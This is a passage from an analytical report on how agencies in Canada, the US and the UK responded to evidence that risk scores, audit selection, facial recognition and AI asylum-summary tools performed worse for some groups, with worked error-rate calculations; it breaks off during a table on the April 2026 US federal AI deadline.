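Requiring a repair to pass testing before the block is lifted is fair only if someone can carry out the tests. If the agency refuses to pay for reviewers or shadow running, no repair can pass, and claimants may wait longer because officials can't use a tool that now works. The decision to impose the block should therefore include a budget for testing and name the person responsible for arranging the tests.

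After a pass, the office could first show the summaries in a random half of type E claims for six months, about 150 claims, and compare the decisions in the two halves. That sample is too small to detect a small difference, but it would reveal a serious one, such as officials making far more mistakes with the summaries. During this period, reviewers should restart the original running ratio, which compares a 10% failure rate with 5%, and the software should restore the block automatically if the ratio reaches 20. The permission should apply only to the version that passed, so the next major update would need a new test.

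## What agencies did after four adverse findings

Canada's prison service, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Detroit's police and police forces across the United Kingdom have had to respond to evidence that a tool might be failing one group of people. Their responses ranged from rules that a federal court can enforce to a restriction that lasted about a month. These cases are well documented because they reached the courts, Congress or the press. They can't show how often agencies act on a bad result, because an agency that quietly fixed a tool or ignored a warning would probably have left no public record.

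### Canada's prisons and *Ewert v Canada*

The Correctional Service of Canada used five psychological and statistical tools to help judge how dangerous prisoners were. The statistical tools add up points for facts such as earlier convictions and convert the total into an estimated risk of reoffending. They are older and simpler than AI, but staff use the results much like a risk score from software. The results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted trips outside prison, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

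Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, complained in 2000 that nobody had shown the tools to be accurate for Indigenous people. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the prison service admitted there were concerns and said it would ask an independent body for an opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed the complaint and told Ewert it would review the tools. Two courts relied on that review when they dismissed his case in 2007. It later emerged that the service had never completed the research.

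Ewert sued again and won in June 2018. By law, the service must "take all reasonable steps to ensure" that its information about prisoners is accurate. The service broke the law because it had known of the concern for years and kept using the tools without checking them. The judges had no failure rate to consider and did not find that Ewert's scores were wrong. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that such tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners if they use them to make decisions about those prisoners.

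Ewert obtained only a declaration that the service had breached its duty, Law Times records. The court rejected his claims under the Canadian constitution and did not ban the tools, set a deadline or order the service to reassess anyone. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the judges said that to keep using the tools, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and that it might have to stop using them for that group depending on the results. The trial judge had moved to bar their use on Indigenous prisoners until a study showed they were reliable, but an appeal court overturned that judgment.

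Such a study has to test whether higher scores go with more reoffending among Indigenous prisoners, and whether a given score means the same risk for them as for everyone else. Suppose 35% of the Indigenous prisoners a tool rates as high risk reoffend, compared with 50% of the other prisoners it rates as high risk. The rating then overstates the risk for Indigenous prisoners relative to the others. The service could correct the risk estimates and keep the ranking if the tool still ranks Indigenous prisoners correctly, but no correction would help if the scores were unrelated to reoffending in that group.

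Both questions are harder to answer because researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. Closer policing of Indigenous people could therefore make a tool that overstates their risk appear accurate.

Wilson and Gutierrez (2014) had already combined studies of a similar tool, a widely used risk questionnaire called the Level of Service Inventory. They found that it predicted reoffending among Aboriginal offenders, but less well than among others. This suggested that the accuracy of Ewert's five tools might also differ between these groups, though a direct study of those tools would be stronger evidence.

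Parliament was more specific than the court. In 2019 it amended the same statute so that officials assessing an Indigenous prisoner's risk may consider certain background factors, such as family and adoption history, only if those factors could lower the risk. This restriction on the use of information applies whichever tool an official uses.

In 2022 Canada's Auditor General found that the service was placing Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at about twice the rate of other men. The audit examined the Custody Rating Scale, which was not one of Ewert's five tools, and found that staff often overrode it. The audit therefore can't show whether the service complied with the ruling, but it shows that a similar concern remained four years later. The 2018 declaration is still the law in 2026. Because the judges set no deadline or required level of accuracy, a prisoner can't easily prove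 that the service has failed to comply without bringing another case.

### US tax audits

The IRS uses software to help choose which tax returns to audit, including those that claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supports low-paid workers, especially those with children. The credit is refundable, so the IRS pays out any amount left over after the person's tax bill. The IRS does most EITC audits by post. It asks for proof, such as evidence that a child lives with the claimant, and often holds the refund until it gets an answer.

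The software does not use race, and the IRS doesn't record it. On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. According to Stanford HAI (2023), a university AI institute, this led Treasury economists to study the audits with academics. They had anonymised data on more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for tax year 2014, or about one audit for every 190 returns.

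*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. The researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. Using these probabilities to classify each person as Black or not would have misclassified many people, so the researchers calculated a range for the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers.

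Suppose the IRS audits 1% of 10,000 taxpayers who each have an 80% chance of being Black, and 0.4% of another 10,000 who each have a 20% chance.

- One method divides each group's audits by race in the same proportions as its members. That gives 88 audits of 10,000 Black taxpayers and 52 audits of 10,000 others, a ratio of 1.7. The result is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others who have similar names and addresses.
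- The other method draws a straight line through the two audit rates and extends it to people who are certainly Black or certainly not. Their audit rates would be 1.2% and 0.2%, a ratio of 6. The result is too high if people of the same race are audited more often when they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, because the method attributes that difference to race as well.

If both conditions hold, the true ratio is between 1.7 and 6. In the real data, Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They checked the two conditions using taxpayers whose race appeared in North Carolina voter records. If Black taxpayers filed one return in eight, a ratio of 2.9 would mean audit rates of about 1.3% for Black taxpayers and 0.44% for others.

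EITC claims account for much of the gap, partly because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often. Black claimants were also more likely to be audited than other claimants, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*.

To find out why, the researchers simulated different ways of choosing EITC returns. They used data from IRS audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which avoids selective labels. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The gap in audit rates tended to grow when the simulated IRS aimed to avoid audits that found nothing, looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, or limited the number of complex returns it audited.

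Avoiding fruitless audits can conflict with recovering the most money, even in a choice between two returns. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of containing a $1,000 error and a more complex one has a 50% chance of containing a $10,000 error. An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits would choose the simple return, though auditing the complex one would bring in $5,000 on average instead of $900.

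The IRS had practical reasons to prefer simple cases. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the IRS can close an average EITC audit in five hours. The estimated share of EITC payments that were improper also rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, though many of these resulted from honest mistakes about complicated rules.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told senators that the agency's own early work supported the finding. That September he announced that it would substantially reduce postal audits of people claiming the EITC and certain other refundable credits, and would change how it selected EITC returns. Reducing the number of audits can narrow the overall gap without making the selection any fairer, as these invented figures show:

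| Audits per 100,000 taxpayers | Black | Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit audits before the cut | 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Other audits | 300 | 250 | 1.2 |
| All audits before the cut | 1,300 | 450 | 2.9 |
| All audits after halving credit audits | 800 | 350 | 2.3 |

Even after the cut in tax credit audits, Black taxpayers still face these audits at five times the rate of other taxpayers. Only changing how the software selects returns would change that disparity.

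The cut was a management decision, so later managers could reverse it without a vote or a court ruling. President Trump revoked Biden's equity order in January 2025, and the IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of that year. An agency with fewer staff will probably do fewer audits, but it may also rely more on cheap audits by mail. The final version of Elzayn and colleagues' study, published in 2025, still uses returns for 2014. The IRS would need a new estimate based on returns it selected for audit after the change to know whether the gap has narrowed.

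### Detroit police

Detroit police use software to compare a suspect's face, often taken from security footage, with a database of photographs. It returns photographs of people who look similar, and a detective decides whether to investigate any of them. In January 2020 officers arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. He was innocent, but the software had matched an unclear image of the thief to his old driving licence photo.

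Williams sued in April 2021 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says his case and other wrongful arrests revealed that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these arrests, because people whom police wrongly suspected but never arrested may not know they were suspected.

The arrests show how the error got past human checks. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, every known wrongful arrest in Detroit involving the technology followed a lineup based only on a facial recognition match. In Williams's case, the witness was a security contractor who had seen only the video.

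A lineup of this kind is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the software has already picked someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose 30 of every 100 matches are correct, and witnesses pick the suspect from a lineup 70% of the time when the suspect is the culprit and 40% of the time when the suspect is an innocent lookalike. They would identify 21 culprits and 28 innocent people, so most identifications would be wrong. If the innocent suspects looked no more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, witnesses might pick them only 10% of the time. They would then identify seven innocent people, and three-quarters of the identifications would be correct.

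Detroit's earlier restriction depended on the type of crime. In September 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, which provides civilian oversight, limited facial recognition to violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. The new rule would have barred the search for the watch thief, which detectives had already run. But limiting the tool to serious crimes doesn't make it more accurate in those cases. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The restriction did not protect her because carjacking is a violent crime, and a mistake in a carjacking case can lead to a much longer sentence than a mistake in a shoplifting case.

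The police chief announced new rules that August, while Williams's lawsuit was still pending. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the chief wanted evidence, apart from the technology, that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

The June 2024 settlement made stricter rules enforceable. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest someone based solely on a match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They must have independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold a lineup. This restriction addresses the error in Williams's case, and it applies to both thefts and carjackings.

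Facial recognition examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that makes a search less reliable. Investigators and examiners must complete the relevant parts of standard forms for every search, according to the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024).

The settlement also required the police department's Civil Rights Division to audit, within 180 days (by about the end of 2024), all cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, the department must tell the prosecutor, who may then tell the defence, according to the ACLU's (2024) summary of the terms. People who have already served a sentence therefore depend on a prosecutor to tell them or their lawyers.

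The federal court can enforce the settlement for four years, until about mid-2028. During that time the department may not weaken the protections and must tell the ACLU of Michigan about any change before adopting it.

### UK police database searches

British police can compare an image of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns faces that score above a set threshold. A trained operator and an investigator are both supposed to check the results and look for other evidence. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

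In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how testers photographed 401 volunteers and compared the images with about 180,000 custody photographs. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches. Testers ran another 3,914 searches without it, so any face the software returned above the threshold was a false match.

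| Threshold | Searches that found the person, when present | False matches: all | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 71.6% | 26.8% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

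At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 4.0% for Asian people. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. NPL did not adjust for multiple comparisons, but the differences in false match rates between white people and both Black and Asian people, and between Black women and Black men, were large enough to remain statistically significant after a strict correction.

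Newspapers reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. This ratio comes from the results at the 0.80 threshold and is very imprecise, because the 0.1% rate among white women probably represents a single search. The rate for Black women is more reliable, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. The ratio can also be misleading when comparing thresholds. At 0.70 it was only about five, even though seven in ten searches for Black women produced a false match.

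A false match can make an innocent person in the database a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search image, so the harm also depends on whose images police submit. NPL estimated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, white men would make up 29% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70, more than any other group. Black women would make up 9% at that threshold and about 4% with no threshold. Raising the threshold therefore increases Black women's share of false matches, although it reduces the number for everyone.

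Neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council would say which threshold police were using. The Home Office did say that, at that threshold, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches when that person was in the database. This matches the results for thresholds of 0.80 and below, so police were probably using a threshold at which the false match rate for Black women was about 10% or more.

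Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and quickly raised the threshold for a possible match to a level that greatly reduced it. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained the council's documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the leaders reversed the decision the following month. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer searches would have returned a possible match each month.

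The documents don't show how many of those lost matches were correct, but the test results allow a rough estimate. Suppose the new threshold was no higher than 0.90 and the software worked as well on police images as it did in the tests. It would then have found at least 92% of the people who were in the database, so a match rate of 14% means that at most about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. The earlier match rate was 56%, so at least 41 percentage points of it, or nearly three-quarters of the matches, would have been false.

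Images from security cameras are often much worse than NPL's test photographs, though, and blur can push a correct match below the threshold too. Police may therefore have lost many good leads. They could have checked what detectives had found in a few hundred of the searches that produced a match only at the lower threshold. Without that check, the fall from 56% to 14% was poor evidence that the higher threshold did more harm than good.

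Few people outside policing knew about the bias for more than a year. Ministers learned of it in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said it seemed clear that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

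The Home Office responded that trained people check every match, but NPL had not tested whether those checks correct the bias. Police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments, as the public sector equality duty requires. The Home Office bought another algorithm, which it said could run without significant differences between groups, and planned to test it in operation early in 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches.

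The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, inspectors also found that forces did not always record their searches. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If that figure is comparable with the earlier ones, searches are now far less restricted than when only 14% returned a possible match.

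Wilding and Boffey note that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. The missing records will make it harder to find out. In November 2026 the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

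### Who forced each change, and whether it fitted and lasted

| Case | Who forced the change | What the limit covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian prisons | One prisoner, through the courts | No limit on the tools, but a duty to research their accuracy | The declaration stands, with no deadline |
| US tax audits | Government and academic researchers, then senators | Postal audits of certain refundable credits | IRS managers can reverse it at any time |
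| Detroit police | Wrongly arrested people and the ACLU | Arrests and lineups based only on a match | A court can enforce it until mid-2028 |
| UK police searches | Police leaders, after a test the Home Office commissioned | Every match below a higher threshold | Police leaders dropped it within about a month |

Involving a court doesn't guarantee a lasting restriction. Canada's highest court ruled against the prison service but let the service decide what to do about the tools. Detroit's settlement is more effective on paper because detectives can tell exactly what it forbids and the ACLU of Michigan gets advance notice of changes. The UK restriction had no outside support because neither the regulator nor the public knew about it when forces asked to restore the old threshold.

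Detroit's evidence rule best fits the fault it was meant to fix, because it prevents police from treating a witness's choice of a lookalike as confirmation. The IRS reduced audits in roughly the right type of case, but this could also let some incorrect claims through. The UK's higher threshold applied to every search, including those for older white men, who already had very few false matches. A separate threshold for Black women would have raised the legal problems of restricting by race and sex.

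UK police could have kept the lower threshold and adopted Detroit's rule on evidence. They would have kept their leads while making it harder to arrest someone because of a false match. But police would still have investigated innocent people, and Black women would still have faced more false matches than white women. A higher threshold reduces both problems, so there is a reasonable case for combining it with the evidence rule, at least for crimes where losing a lead would do less harm.

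## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office uses two AI tools in its asylum casework. Public information covers these tools from small pilots in 2024 to checks on live cases in 2026. In the pilot of the summary tool, specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9%. After the launch, specialists checked 203 summaries from an estimated 70,000 cases, and 45 of the summaries failed.

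An asylum caseworker has to establish what happened to the claimant and what conditions are like in the country the claimant left. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions about a country using the Home Office's policy notes. Both tools run on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group. The group, a British digital-rights organisation, wants both tools suspended.

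The search tool is likely to do worst on unusual claims. The country notes it relies on are already summaries, and Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the Home Office is slow to update them. If the notes barely mention a small religious sect, for example, a caseworker who asks about it may get a fluent answer that misses what matters to the claim.

### The 2024 pilots

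The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in four decision-making units, two for each tool. The Home Office picked units that were available, so they may not be typical.

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
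| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was a 32% reduction, which implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 with one. With the search tool, they saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the evaluation does not describe random assignment. The comparison group for summaries had only 15 people, so a few slow readers could have noticeably changed the average.

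The Home Office checked the quality of decisions by assessing a sample from each group using Calibre, its system for recording quality reviews. A similar share passed with and without each tool. For the summary tool, none of the reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. But the evaluation doesn't report how many decisions were sampled or what share passed, so readers can't tell how large a difference would have to be for the check to detect it.

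A larger problem is that specialists had already removed the summaries they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims without one. The pilot therefore measured only how caseworkers decide with vetted summaries, and could not show how bad summaries affect decisions. The Home Office could hardly have kept vetting the summary for every claim, because a check longer than 23 minutes takes more time than the summary saves.

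Ministers and critics have both quoted the evaluation's finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That was six of the 26 people who answered the survey. The 5% who lacked confidence in the search tool's accuracy were two people out of 39. These answers can suggest problems to investigate, but they are very weak evidence of how often either tool is wrong.

In the evaluation, outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between caseworkers with and without summaries, but the numbers were too small to test every characteristic fully. For the search tool, outcomes looked similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. The Home Office recommended continuous monitoring early in any rollout, partly to make sure that the tools' effects did not differ among types of case. It also suggested assessing "a wider variety of case types".

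### Going live

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. On 20 April, a week before the summary tool's launch, Alex Norris, the minister responsible for asylum, was still relying on the pilot for its error rate. He cited the 9% and 23% figures in a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

On 28 April Norris told Parliament that the summary tool had become operational the day before, and that the approach to its ongoing evaluation "is being set out". The Home Office had therefore launched the tool before deciding how to monitor it. In another answer that day, Norris said the tool was not yet operational and that analysts planned further evaluations "in due course". The Home Office appears to have published no evaluation since that of the pilot in April 2025.

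Most of what is known about the live checks comes from a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group. Two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, helped by tabling 11 written questions. Open Rights Group also used freedom of information responses and two ministerial letters, one from Norris on 22 June and one from his successor, Anna Turley, on 7 August. The count of 203 may not come from the letters, because *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post about the same disclosures, links it to a freedom of information request about quality checks after launch.

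### Two stages of review

In the first review, specialists assessed 203 summaries. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 without a published result. A summary gets a second review if it fails or if someone flags it. Specialists had reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. More summaries reached the second stage than failed the first, so at least 11 of the 56 must have got there some other way. If all 19 summaries without a result had been flagged, the second stage would have had 64. Some of the 56 might also have come from outside the original sample, for example if a caseworker reported them.

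The Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service, reports in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* that Open Rights Group calculated two failure rates from these figures.

| Failures counted | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment: 45 of 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Second review: 30 of 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

The intervals use the Wilson method described earlier, which requires a random sample, and it is unclear whether the Home Office chose the 203 at random. If specialists looked for files that seemed likely to be bad, both rates are too high. The 15% is also correct only if all 30 summaries came from the original sample.

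The 15% rate takes into account a second specialist's review, which covered only summaries that had failed or been flagged. The specialist could clear summaries that the first reviewer had marked too harshly, but could not catch unflagged ones that the first reviewer had wrongly passed. If first reviewers also wrongly passed some summaries, the true rate is higher than 15%. A second review of 50 randomly chosen passes would give a rough estimate of how much higher.

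### Did the summaries get worse?

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, and chance probably isn't the main reason. The evaluation does not give the number of summaries specialists checked. But if the 334 logged cases were the 91% that remained after the check, there were about 367 summaries, and the interval around 9% is roughly 6% to 12%. That is well below the interval for the first assessment but overlaps slightly with the one for the second review.

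The comparison is still uncertain because the marking seems to have changed. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. According to a Home Office reply from September that Illingworth quotes, a summary in live use fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. Relevance, one of three other criteria on the marking form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score cannot fail a summary.

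Suppose a claimant describes two arrests and the summary mentions only one. Everything in the summary is true, so it could score well for consistency, and a specialist might still find it a useful overview of the case. The pilot's reviewers should have removed it for missing information. By the pilot's standard, the live failure rate could therefore be higher than 22%. But live reviewers can also fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful, and the pilot's reviewers may have let such summaries through. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without seeing the marks.

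The Home Office could settle this by re-marking pilot and live summaries blind, but outsiders can't. In June 2026 the data protection regulator ruled that the Home Office was entitled to withhold information about how it evaluated the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

The number of faulty summaries is probably large, whatever happened to the error rate. If the sample was representative and there were 70,000 summaries, between about 10,000 and 15,500 of them would have been faulty. Even if caseworkers caught nine out of ten of these, they would have decided at least 1,000 claims after relying on a faulty summary.

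### What 203 checks can show about a case type

The estimate of 70,000 is rough. It is the Home Office's average of 17,515 cases a month multiplied by four, but the summary tool was operational for only about three of those months, and some cases handled in a month may not produce a new summary. If the real total was 50,000, specialists checked 0.4% instead of 0.3%.

This hardly affects the overall failure rate, whose precision depends on the 203 reviews and not on the share of cases they represent. It is the small number of reviews that makes it so difficult to learn anything about rare case types:

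| Case type's share of claims | Cases in 70,000 | Expected reviews in a random 203 | Chance of no reviews at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 140 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1% | 700 | 2 | 13% |
| 5% | 3,500 | 10 | Almost none |
| 18% | 12,600 | 37 | Almost none |

The 1% row might represent claimants from a less common nationality. If summaries failed in 44% of their cases, twice the overall rate, and two were reviewed, both would pass 31% of the time.

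The Home Office could have learned much more from the same number of reviews. Because failures are so common, about 30 reviews are enough for a good chance of detecting a case type that fails 44% of the time instead of 22%. Specialists could have chosen six case types they had reason to worry about, reviewed 30 summaries of each, and had 23 reviews left over.

The Home Office may already have enough reviews to compare the failure rate for one type of claim, those with an additional interview, with the rate for the others. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that almost 18% of completed interviews between October 2024 and June 2025 required an additional interview. An additional interview can add to or correct the original one, which gives a summary tool more opportunities to make errors. If the share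 was similar in 2026 and the sample was random, about 37 of the 203 summaries would belong to claims of this type. The Home Office would only need to look up which ones they were to make the comparison.

No such comparison has been published for this or any other case type, and there is no public evidence that the Home Office restricted the summary tool after the failures. It is also unclear whether anyone told the caseworkers handling the 45 claims that their summaries had failed. In the pilot, those caseworkers would have had to work without a summary.

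Poor records may be part of the difficulty. In 2023 the inspectorate recommended that the Home Office routinely collect data on claimants' vulnerability and protected characteristics, such as race and disability. Tuckett found that the recommendation was still open in late 2025, with the deadline extended to March 2026. Decision-making units also could not see the outcomes of their appeals in the asylum casework system, though the Home Office expected to fix that by the end of 2025. Until it did, the units had no systematic way to notice if appeals kept succeeding in one type of claim.

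### The search tool

In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists and the team that writes the country notes were still testing the search tool. In August his successor, Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped, the Electronic Immigration Network reports. Neither Turley nor the Home Office appears to have given a reason in public. The Home Office might have considered the tool proven after a year of use, or moved its specialists to the new summary tool, but both explanations are guesses.

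The pilot did not measure the search tool's error rate. It recorded whether caseworkers trusted the answers and whether they thought the answers were sufficient, which they did for 82% of queries. But a caseworker who doesn't know that a country's government changed its policy last month can be satisfied with an answer that leaves this out.

Testing could restart without much preparation. According to Norris, the Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask the tool, so specialists could sample questions about each country and compare the tool's answers with the full notes. They could sample more questions about countries where conditions are changing quickly, since the tool's sources are most likely to be out of date there.

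### Whether caseworkers catch the errors

The Home Office's main reply is that neither tool decides anything. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality reviews check whether they considered every document. If caseworkers do read all the evidence, a bad summary should rarely affect the result.

Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent on transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a claim can read the transcript faster without skipping any of it, and some caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the time fell by about a third, from 72 minutes to 49, and the pilot did not test whether the faster readers noticed as much.

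Working conditions also make thorough checking less likely. In the inspectorate's 2025 survey of caseworkers, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and only 2% said quality. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months. Tuckett also found problems with the routine quality reviews, which technical specialists carry out. Senior caseworkers who checked the specialists' work rated only 38% of their assessments of decisions as satisfactory. The reviews don't mark the summaries themselves, and if they are unreliable, they are a weak safeguard against bad ones.

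Caseworkers can report a faulty summary by email. Illingworth found that seven reports arrived in four months, while the sample implies 10,000 or more failures. The low number of reports is therefore not evidence that the summaries are good.

Caseworkers were not necessarily doing well before the summary tool arrived. Inspectors calculated that only 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, against a target of 75%. The Home Office calculated 62% for the same period. Reviewers judged that just 6% of decisions had probably reached the wrong outcome. A good summary might well help an inexperienced caseworker who would otherwise lose track of a long interview. To find out, the Home Office would have to compare decisions made with unvetted summaries to decisions made without any.

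### The legal opinion and the call for suspension

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. It starts from the rule that an asylum decision must take account of all material facts. Both tools write new text instead of pointing the caseworker to the original, so they can leave out a fact that the law requires the caseworker to consider. The barristers also objected that the Home Office had not explained what it counted as accurate in the pilot, and had measured only confidence in the search tool.

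The barristers' strongest argument is that the Home Office does not tell claimants about the AI or show them the summaries of their interviews, so claimants cannot point out errors such as the omission of a second arrest. The barristers thought this secrecy was probably unlawful because it is unfair, and that it might also breach data protection law because people cannot correct inaccurate data about themselves. The Home Office could reply that claimants can correct the interview record, which caseworkers must rely on. The strength of that reply depends on how closely caseworkers read the record.

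The opinion also questions whether the Home Office met its equality duty and followed the government's AI Playbook. The Home Office says its equality assessments show that it complied with the duty, but it has not published them. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, reports that the Home Office confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles and pointed to the pilots as an explanation. The pilots began before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but both rollouts came afterwards.

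The opinion is an argument commissioned by a campaign group, not a court ruling. The barristers wrote it before the summary tool went live, so they had only the 9% figure. The live results make their concerns about accuracy more serious.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, help the claimants affected, and commission an independent audit of the tools' accuracy in live use. Suspending the summary tool would add about 27,000 staff hours of work for every 70,000 cases, if the pilot's estimate of 23 minutes saved per case holds. That is a lot for a service with a backlog, though the saving is not yet visible in the overall figures. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Many other things could explain the fall, including staff turnover and changes in the cases waiting.

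Restricting the summaries to certain case types would normally be better than suspending them, but the Home Office would have to know which types the tool summarises well. Without a breakdown by case type, it can't show that the summaries are safe enough for any particular group. It could suspend them for a few months, test them through shadow running, and bring them back for the case types that pass. Any restriction would also have to cover other software, because a caseworker who lost the official summary might paste the transcript into Copilot or ChatGPT. Tuckett found that some caseworkers had used these tools inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

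The inspector has not taken a clear position on the summary tool. Tuckett's report came out in June 2026, but inspectors gathered evidence between June and December 2025, before the tool's full launch. Only six of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey had used it. Tuckett described AI in asylum casework as in its infancy, found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied, and made no recommendation specifically about AI.

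Open Rights Group has called for the inspectorate to examine both tools, and in October it reported that no independent inspection had taken place. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit, because it considers the tools "still in early deployment and iteration". Every asylum caseworker has had access to the search tool since July 2025.

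## Why adverse findings often lead to no restriction

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document safeguards for their high-impact AI or stop using it. Few rules require agencies to shut down noncompliant tools by a fixed date, so the results are useful evidence of how agencies respond to such a deadline. Some agencies stopped using tools, others relabeled a tool so that the rule no longer applied, and several published nothing.

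### The April 2026 deadline

The most detailed account is *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, from the federal technology news site FedScoop. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies soon after the deadline and checked their public inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
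| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Reported compliance for its one high-impact use, but listed monitoring as in progress and independent review as incomplete |
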